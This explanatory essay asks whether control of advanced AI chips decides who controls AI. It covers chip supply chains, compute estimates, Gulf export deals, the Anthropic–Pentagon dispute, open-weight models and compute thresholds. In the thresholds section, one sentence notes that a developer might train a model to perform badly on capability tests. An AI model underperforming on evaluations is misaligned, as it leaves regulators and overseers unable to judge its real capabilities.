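# Does control of advanced chips decide who controls AI?

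## How AI is made, and the two views of what controls it

AI systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips in very large data centres. A few companies design those chips, one company in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and one company in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest circuits. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022. A field of policy has also grown up around compute governance, which means using control over computing hardware to observe, steer or restrict AI development.

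People disagree about how much power the hardware confers. On the chip view, access to advanced chips determines who can build and direct frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given date. The social-structure view comes from an older line of thought about technology and wealth. On this view, invention and capital, including chips, depend on prior social and legal arrangements, and those arrangements determine who controls AI.

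### What goes into an AI system

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. It also includes the skilled people who produce and combine them. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, counted in operations or chips. Data is the text, images and recordings a system learns from, including the examples and ratings that paid workers write for it. Algorithms are the procedures, written as code, that determine a system's structure and how it learns.

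The inputs can partly substitute for one another. For example, a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, came from a new idea, since its developers used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

The list leaves out money because money buys the other inputs, but few organisations have enough of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The explorer is one of several public datasets from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it.

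### Training a model and running it

Current AI models are neural networks, which are in effect very long lists of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly passes data through the network, measures how far the output is from what the developers want, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. The amount of computation required grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of passes through it. Developers then improve the trained model, for instance by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

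Running the model to answer a user's question, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that a training run takes, but OpenAI's products have around a billion users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and training, with a larger share for research and training the year before. It also estimates that most of the research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the well-known large training runs.

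A trained model is a file, which its developer can keep private or publish as an open-weight model that others can run and change. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy runs on relatively little compute, so an outsider would struggle to find out which computers are running it. Training a frontier model, or serving one to hundreds of millions of people, takes many more chips, which are much harder to hide from anyone who wants to control AI through hardware.

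### From a chip design to a data centre

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work, of the class that US export rules restrict. Its three main components are a logic die, which does the arithmetic; stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die, which hold the numbers it is working on; and an advanced package, which joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before, by which time the memory has already been bought.

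**Design.** Nvidia, an American company, designs chips and pays others to make them. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for top-end AI chips. That range somewhat understates the alternatives, because several large users design their own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei alongside Nvidia. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because it had chips of its own design.

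**Lithography.** A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines (The Edge Singapore, October 2025). EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML sells few machines by the standards of most industries. It sold 66 new lithography systems in the third quarter of 2025, including older, non-EUV types (ASML, 2025).

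**Fabrication.** Factories then etch and layer the pattern into working circuits. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including much simpler chips, was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The industry labels each generation of its processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, though the labels no longer describe the size of every feature. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises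 68.7%*.

**Memory.** Three firms share the market for high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of it, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to rounded figures from Counterpoint Research (2026). The ranking is less settled than in lithography or fabrication, since a year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Manufacturers have shifted factory capacity away from ordinary computer memory to meet demand from AI, and S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect SK Hynix's prices for ordinary memory to rise 265% over the year.

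**Packaging.** TSMC also runs the leading advanced packaging process, called CoWoS. Its capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and buyers still queued for it. *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* (Zuhair) reports a projection from the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that Nvidia alone would take more than half of the 2026 supply.

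Economists call an input a binding constraint if a little more of it would raise output now. This is different from concentration, which is how few companies supply the input. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year, even though fabrication was far more concentrated than memory. The binding constraint also changes over time. The market research firm TrendForce, in a release that I-Connect007 carried as *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, describes TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity as scarce too, and says that Nvidia anticipated the shortage and bought early. By October 2026 Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for future components and capacity,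 up from $119 billion two quarters before. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

**The data centre.** Finished chips go into buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rent nearly all the compute they use. The table gives compute in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed on paper as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The usage figures come from Epoch AI, and the ownership data mostly from its *AI Chip Owners*.

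| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
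| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The intervals are too wide to say with confidence whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead. Rivals also rent capacity to each other, and SpaceX now leases some of its own to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to other work, such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts.

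### The chip view

Put as an argument, the chip view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI needs very large amounts of compute.
2. Governments and firms can count chips and withhold them.
3. Nobody can withhold the other inputs in the same way.
4. So whoever controls chips controls AI.

The second and third premises rest on how chips differ physically from algorithms and skilled people. While one user's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that computing time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. Many people can use a published algorithm at once, and withdrawing the paper doesn't stop those who have already downloaded it. Skilled people are hard to measure, and free societies rightly limit a government's power to stop them from working or moving.

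Elly Rostoum takes this view in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calling compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability". Her argument covers electricity and grid connections as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues defend something close to the first three premises, but not the fourth. They write that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, and that governing compute is only part of governing AI.

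The conclusion also leaves open who controls the chips. ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies each control a different stage of the supply chain, and each answers to at least one government.

### The social-structure view

The rival argument begins further back, with where chips come from:

1. Chips and AI models are inventions.
2. Invention depends on organised communities of people.
3. Capital depends on law.
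4. So control of AI lies with whoever shapes those communities and laws.

Social structure here means the lasting arrangements among people that shape production: property, contract, firms, states, schools and professional communities. Under the first premise, a chip exists only because people organised to make it, unlike ore in the ground. Under the second, inventors work with skills, instruments and problems they got from other people, so a country cannot gain the ability to make EUV machines just by acquiring one.

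In the third premise, capital means wealth that earns its owner a return. A data centre earns a return only while courts uphold the owner's title and enforce customers' rental contracts. The legal arrangements for AI hardware are already elaborate. Some data centres belong to joint ventures between a technology company and outside investors, and some serve as collateral for loans.

Parts of this argument are much older than computers, and their best-known precursor is Karl Marx's account of how technology and social relations shape each other. Among recent work on AI hardware, that of Muldoon and colleagues comes closest to this argument. They follow ChatGPT's supply chain from mines to discarded electronics and treat it as a political struggle over labour, land and profit, whereas proponents of the chip view tend to treat it as a series of technical bottlenecks. Muldoon and colleagues do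 not deny that the bottlenecks exist, and they think the dominance of a few firms creates opportunities for regulation and also for resistance by workers and local communities.

### What the two views would have to disagree about

Suppose the US government bars a foreign lab from buying advanced chips, and the lab's next model comes out late and weaker. An advocate of the chip view will say that control of chips caused this, while a defender of the social-structure view will attribute it to the law, the officials who enforce it, and the allied governments that cooperated. Both explanations can be true, so the two sides do not yet disagree.

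The trouble is that "depends on" and "control" each have two meanings. AI developers depend on chips in the sense that production would stop next month if someone cut off the supply. Chips depend on universities and contract law in the sense that they would never have existed, or could not last, without them. "Control" can mean the power to block a rival's project or the power to choose what one's own project builds and for whose benefit, and someone with the first power may have little of the second.

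The two views conflict only if these words mean the same thing in both, and both concern the same people and period. In that case, people who hold the two views would disagree about, for example, whether a state with good laboratories and deep capital markets but no access to advanced chips could build frontier AI within five years. They would also disagree about a state that has the chips but lacks the laboratories and capital markets.

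## What it means to control AI

Besides blocking a rival's project or steering one's own, "control of AI" can mean deciding how people use a finished system, or taking the money it earns. It helps to separate four powers:

1. The power to build. A party has this if it can bring together the chips, people, data and money that a frontier system takes, and produce one.
2. The power to stop. A party has this if it can keep somebody else from building or running a system, whether by withholding an input, forbidding the work or destroying the equipment.
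3. The power to direct use. A party has this if it decides what a finished system does and for whom. Developers exercise some of it in training, when they make a model refuse certain requests, and some of it later, through contract terms and the closing of accounts.
4. The power to take the returns, meaning the income from a system or the rise in value of the company that owns it.

A company or investor can have one kind of power over AI without having the others. ASML could stall the production of better chips by refusing to ship its machines, but it can't build a language model. A pension fund that owns Nvidia shares receives some of the returns without directing anything. Each power also varies in degree, so a supplier that can only delay a rival's model by a year has less control than one that can prevent it altogether.

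### Effective power and legal right

A party has effective power over an outcome if its attempt to bring it about would succeed after everyone else had reacted. It has a legal right if courts and officials would recognise its claim. Power and rights usually go together because officials enforce rights, but either can exist alone. A lab with smuggled chips can train a model on them without any right to do so. A developer whose licence forbids a use may be unable to find out who is breaking the licence. The philosopher G. A. Cohen based his reading of Marx on powers in this sense, which he described without reference to law.

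Control of AI depends heavily on how other people react. A board, for example, can pass a valid resolution and discover within days that nobody will carry it out.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board governed a commercial subsidiary. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

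Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its compute, but had no seat on the board. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

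Altman and the staff prevailed because the staff could stop the company's work by leaving. The board would then have kept the company's name, models and legal authority, but with almost nobody to build the next system. Its legal authority still gave it leverage, because Altman could not return without the directors' agreement. In exchange for agreeing, the directors got an outside review of his conduct and a new board that he did not at first sit on.

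Microsoft never publicly threatened to cut off OpenAI's access to chips, but its hardware made the staff's threat to leave believable, because researchers who leave a lab need somewhere to train models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that week that his company had the people, the compute, the data and the rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Since the data and the rights also mattered to that claim, the effect of hardware can't be isolated from this episode. The employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If they had sided with the board, Microsoft could have restricted OpenAI's compute as far as its contract allowed, but it would have had far fewer people able to build a replacement.

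### Data centres in the Gulf

The OpenAI crisis took place inside one country and one legal system. In the Gulf, the chips are in one country, another country sets the terms, and a foreign company often runs the machines.

Until 2025 the United States barred large sales of AI chips to the Gulf states because it feared they would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, as Hancock reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026).

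The terms have since diverged. Those for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) come from a July 2026 US rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Those for Qatar come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes the Saudi position.

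| Recipient | Volume | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UAE: G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No limit stated in the July rule | No licence needed until 6 April 2027; after that, only with renewed US approval |
| UAE: eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | No limit stated | No licence needed, and no expiry date |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | A licence that the United States can revoke |
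| Qatar: QAI, the national AI company | Up to 100,000 chips through 2028 | Rules on physical and remote access, and checks on customers |
| Qatar: data centres that US companies run | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 | The same |

These are upper limits, and much of the capacity does not exist yet. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others, were due to come online in 2026. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calls the project's progress unclear.

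The United States can stop these projects, and it has begun to use that power to seek further powers. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must reapply for their status if they have not become US companies by the April deadline. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves, and export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). It might require only incorporation in a US state, or it might require the sale of a majority stake, which G42 has reportedly discussed. In such a sale, Abu Dhabi would give up ownership of its main AI company to keep its supply of chips.

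The US also keeps leverage over chips after they are delivered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, restricts foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in the US rules, or roughly 760 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can need a new US authorisation if their use changes. This legal right gives the US effective power only where its officials can learn who a data centre's customers are, so the rule requires exporters and data centres to check them.

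Whoever operates advanced chips mostly decides how they are used, within limits that Washington sets. Elly Rostoum recounts in a commentary for CEPA that when Washington considered letting the UAE import 500,000 or more chips a year, officials concentrated on where the chips would be located, who would operate them and what obligations would come with access. She offers this as evidence that compute gives leverage. The officials' focus on operators and obligations is also evidence that possessing chips does not settle who directs their use.

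The Gulf states have some control because they supply the land and electricity. A government that can disconnect a campus can stop it, though it would risk its future chip supply. Gulf investors can also profit from a model without much say over it. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but no Gulf investor holds even 5% of Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM's reading of the company's October 2026 share-offering documents.

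Iran has stopped some of this computing without having the chips or any right over them. Its strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. That month, according to The National, Reuters reported that the UAE was changing its plan from a single five-gigawatt campus to a network of smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities.

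### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Chips are the main subject of the Gulf negotiations. They barely figure in the largest dispute so far over the power to direct use.

The US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024 and later demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for national-security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeal court's account, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept the Department's terms, and it refused the day before.

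The government went far beyond changing supplier. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much larger than the loss of its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million, little for a company that its investors now expect to be worth more than $1.5 trillion.

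Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Anthropic won four of its five claims in that case, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

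The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, given how it has treated similar rulings since 2018.

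Anthropic had leverage because it had a model the Department wanted and the staff who could decide how to train it. The Department's leverage came from its purchasing budget, procurement law and its ability to frighten other customers. Neither side's leverage came from owning chips, and Anthropic rents nearly all of its hardware. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth also proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. Judge Lin thought this hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that the company was a saboteur, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

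The original ban could have affected Anthropic's access to chips indirectly. Amazon and Google own most of the hardware that Anthropic uses, and both sell cloud services to the Department. Read literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between their defence contracts and renting chips to Anthropic. The government retreated from that reading in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that its lawyers accepted that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to defence. Even under the literal reading, the government would have cut off Anthropic's compute by giving orders to the companies that own the chips, without owning them itself.

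The two courts also described Anthropic's control over its models differently. The appeals court majority emphasised that the company builds restrictions into Claude, and found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design the model to refuse tasks the Department considered lawful. Judge Lin found that the company had no hidden access to models already running in national-security systems. These findings can both be right, because Anthropic controls a model's use through training but has to rely on the contract after delivering the model to such a system.

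In practice, each side has used its power to block or end uses of Claude. Anthropic has kept the Department from using Claude for two purposes, and the Department has removed Claude from its own systems. Neither has what it originally wanted. The Department wanted Claude without the restrictions, and Anthropic wanted the contract with the restrictions included.

### Open-weight models

Anthropic could hold out because it had not published its models' weights. The maker of an open-weight model gives up most of its control over how the model is used, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can train away its refusals.

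Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its parameters, so a rough minimum is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one. The user's text takes up some memory too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters at a little over half a byte each, or about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters at one byte each. It needs at least 671 gigabytes, which is slightly more than eight H100s hold but fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's later H200 chips. Somebody who can't buy a server can rent one by the hour. OpenAI's total, by comparison, is more than a million H100s.

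A developer may keep legal rights over an open-weight model but be unable to enforce them. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at People's Liberation Army institutes, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not withdraw copies already downloaded, and suing a foreign army would have achieved little.

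States have the same difficulty. In January 2025 the Biden administration included an export control on model weights in a wider AI rule. The government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 regulation removed the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Serving an open-weight model to a large number of users still takes many chips, so whoever can withhold those chips can limit how much the model is used. The model's maker also keeps the ability to build new models and can choose not to publish the next one, but it shares the returns from the current one with every cloud company that hosts it.

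### One chip owner, one employer, one court

Every party in these cases had some money, some legal power and some access to hardware. A thought experiment can separate these factors. Suppose one party owns every advanced chip in the world, a second employs every AI researcher, and a third runs the courts that enforce the contracts between them.

In this scenario, nobody can build a new model alone. The chip owner has machines but no designers, the employer has designers but no machines to train a model on, and the court has neither.

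The chip owner and the company that employs the researchers can each stop new frontier systems by refusing to cooperate. The chip owner can also switch off models already in service, which would keep running even if every researcher went on strike. The chip owner would also keep its control more easily than the employer if the courts closed, because guards can keep chips in a building. The employer has only a contract with its researchers, who may leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to.

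The employer and the chip owner negotiate how a model is used. The employer can train restrictions into the model, and the chip owner can refuse to run it for certain customers. Any promise to a third party about use depends on the court to enforce it, unless the employer or the chip owner finds it worth keeping.

How the chip owner and the researchers' employer divide the returns depends on what each could earn without a deal. A standard result in bargaining theory, due to the mathematician John Nash, gives each party what it could earn alone plus half of the extra from cooperating. Suppose they could earn 100 together. Without the researchers, the chip owner could earn 40 by running existing open-weight models. Without the chips, the employer could earn 10 from consulting. Cooperation adds 50, so the chip owner gets 40 + 25 = 65 and the employer gets 35. These figures are invented, but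 in general the chip owner does better because its asset has other uses. Nash's solution also assumes that both sides will keep the bargain. If the court refused to enforce it, the chip owner could take the trained model and not pay. The employer might expect this and never start work.

The court therefore affects all four powers, provided that police and officials obey it. It can uphold the chip owner's title or give the chips to somebody else, and it can cap the rent. It has less power over the researchers. Courts in common-law countries will sometimes forbid an employee to work for a competitor, but they will not order anyone to keep working for an employer. A judge could quickly give the chips to a new owner, but that owner would still have to persuade the researchers to come.

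## The argument that chips decide

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues set out the fullest case for governing AI through hardware. The nineteen contributors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and they disagreed about which of the policies they described would be wise. They make a more modest claim than the chip view, which is that compute is the easiest input to regulate and is especially important for the most capable general models.

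The law has changed since then. In early 2024 a US executive order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union has adopted its AI Act, which places extra duties on makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Four properties of compute

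Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, a property that Sastry and colleagues call detectability. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its builders need permits and a grid connection. But most large data centres do ordinary commercial work, and outsiders need the operator's help to tell whether a given one is training AI.

Excludability is a chip holder's power to deny others access to the chips. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to deny people access to an idea, the RSA encryption algorithm.

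Compute is also quantifiable, because an official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, supply is concentrated in a few firms that cannot expand output quickly, so if one turns a buyer away, the buyer will struggle to find another supplier.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the properties depend on one another. For example, a register of every advanced chip is practical while one company makes most of them, but would be much less practical if twenty companies did. Chips will always be physical objects, but their supply could become less concentrated.

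### Three capacities for governments

From these properties Sastry and colleagues derive three things that governments could do better.

**Visibility** is the ability to see who is developing and using AI. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses each type of chip, because they bill for it. A regulator could require them to check the identity of large customers, convert chip-hours into operations, and report anyone who passes a limit. They could do this without reading the customer's code or data. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access requires some foreign data centres to carry out customer checks of this kind.

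**Allocation** is the ability to influence who builds which systems, and when. Sastry and colleagues sketch a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and then sell or lease them out. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast, the reserve might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for six months. This would slow the growth of compute without taking chips from anyone. The reserve would also raise prices, leave governments holding hardware that loses value, and give the people who run it great power over an industry.

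**Enforcement** is the ability to stop or punish violations. One proposal would add a small processor to each chip to hold a digital licence. A regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence expired. An export control could then still bind the buyer after delivery. Sastry and colleagues call such hardware highly speculative.

### The comparison with uranium

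Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium. Miners extract ore and refine it into yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model that may also be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both can be measured. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency have tracked uranium for decades through records, inspections and remote monitoring, and few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. Chips even have an advantage for control, because only one company makes the EUV machines used to produce advanced chips, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

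The comparison with nuclear controls fails in several ways, most of which Sastry and colleagues point out themselves. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and data is the material. Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers can't detect smuggled chips as they might detect nuclear material, and inspectors can't check declarations against radiation readings. The nuclear system also took decades and several crises to build.

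Chips differ from enriched uranium most seriously once a model has been trained. Someone who obtains the model's weights already has the result of the expensive training and needs only enough hardware to run it, whereas someone who obtains a bomb's design still needs enriched uranium. The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls every year, while the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb is fairly stable.

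### How much compute frontier AI needs

The evidence that frontier AI needs very large amounts of compute begins with scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, to the model's size, training data and compute. In the version that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Later research changed the shape of the formula but still found strong returns to scale.

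Modest reductions in loss have come with large gains in what models can do, and developers have spent heavily to achieve those gains. Training compute for notable systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, while the compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers therefore had to nearly triple their spending on training each year.

Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They assume that an H100 chip in training runs at about 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 43,000 H100s for three months. Few organisations could afford that in 2024. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which could in principle have repeated GPT-4's training in about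 11 hours.

Scaling laws, however, only show how much compute helps a particular training method, and can't rule out a new method that needs far less. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, either had a lot of compute or got grants from organisations that did, but such groups also tend to have strong researchers. The record of who reached each level first therefore can't show, on its own, how far researchers could make up for missing chips.

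Training data may become a tighter limit than compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites a projection that language models will use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. More compute would then help less, unless developers could generate good training data artificially, which also takes compute. Developers have also learned to get better answers by using more compute each time a model runs. This weakens the link between training compute and capability but does not reduce the need for chips.

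The premise does not hold for some specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. When researchers set a drug-design tool called MegaSyn to search for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Such systems are not frontier AI as defined here, so they don't refute the premise. But because of them, a government could control every large cluster in the world and still miss some dangerous AI.

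### Whether compute thresholds track risk

Regulators who want to use compute must decide how much of it should attract their attention. The revoked US order and the European Act both set a fixed threshold. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to be useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes her calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

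A good deal of evidence supports her view. Some improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on special tasks or better prompting, raise capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few raise it much more. With a fivefold improvement, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could match one at the European threshold. Developers can also train a large "teacher" model, keep it private, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. The European Act partly closes this loophole by counting the compute used to generate artificial training data.

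The Institute for Law & AI article concedes that compute measures risk imprecisely, but defends compute thresholds as a filter for picking out models for closer scrutiny. Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, and regulators can check it afterwards from billing records. Testing a model's capabilities measures danger more directly, but it is expensive, has no standard method and usually can't be done until the model exists. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them. The article therefore recommends using compute to decide which models to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) likewise treats compute as one tool among many, with capability tests as a supplement.

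This reply answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, since a filter can be useful without being exact, but it works less well against the objection that the threshold goes out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. If regulators leave the threshold alone, they will have more and more models to examine. If they raise it to follow the frontier, they will stop examining smaller models just as better methods make those models more capable. The European Commission can change its threshold, but the Act contains no formula for this, so a regulator would have to keep deciding whether it wants to cover the leading models or all models above a fixed level of capability.

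### How long exclusion lasts

The same choice determines how long it is worth withholding chips from someone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of getting more out of each unit of compute. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level on the same budget (the performance effect).

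Suppose training a model to find flaws in well-defended software takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms then make training ten times as efficient, so it takes 3 × 10²⁵. The table shows how this affects three imaginary developers.

| Developer | Training budget, in operations | Could reach the capability before | Can reach it after | What the budget is now worth, in old operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
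| Large | 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes | 10²⁸ |
| Medium | 10²⁶ | No | Yes | 10²⁷ |
| Small | 10²⁵ | No | No | 10²⁶ |

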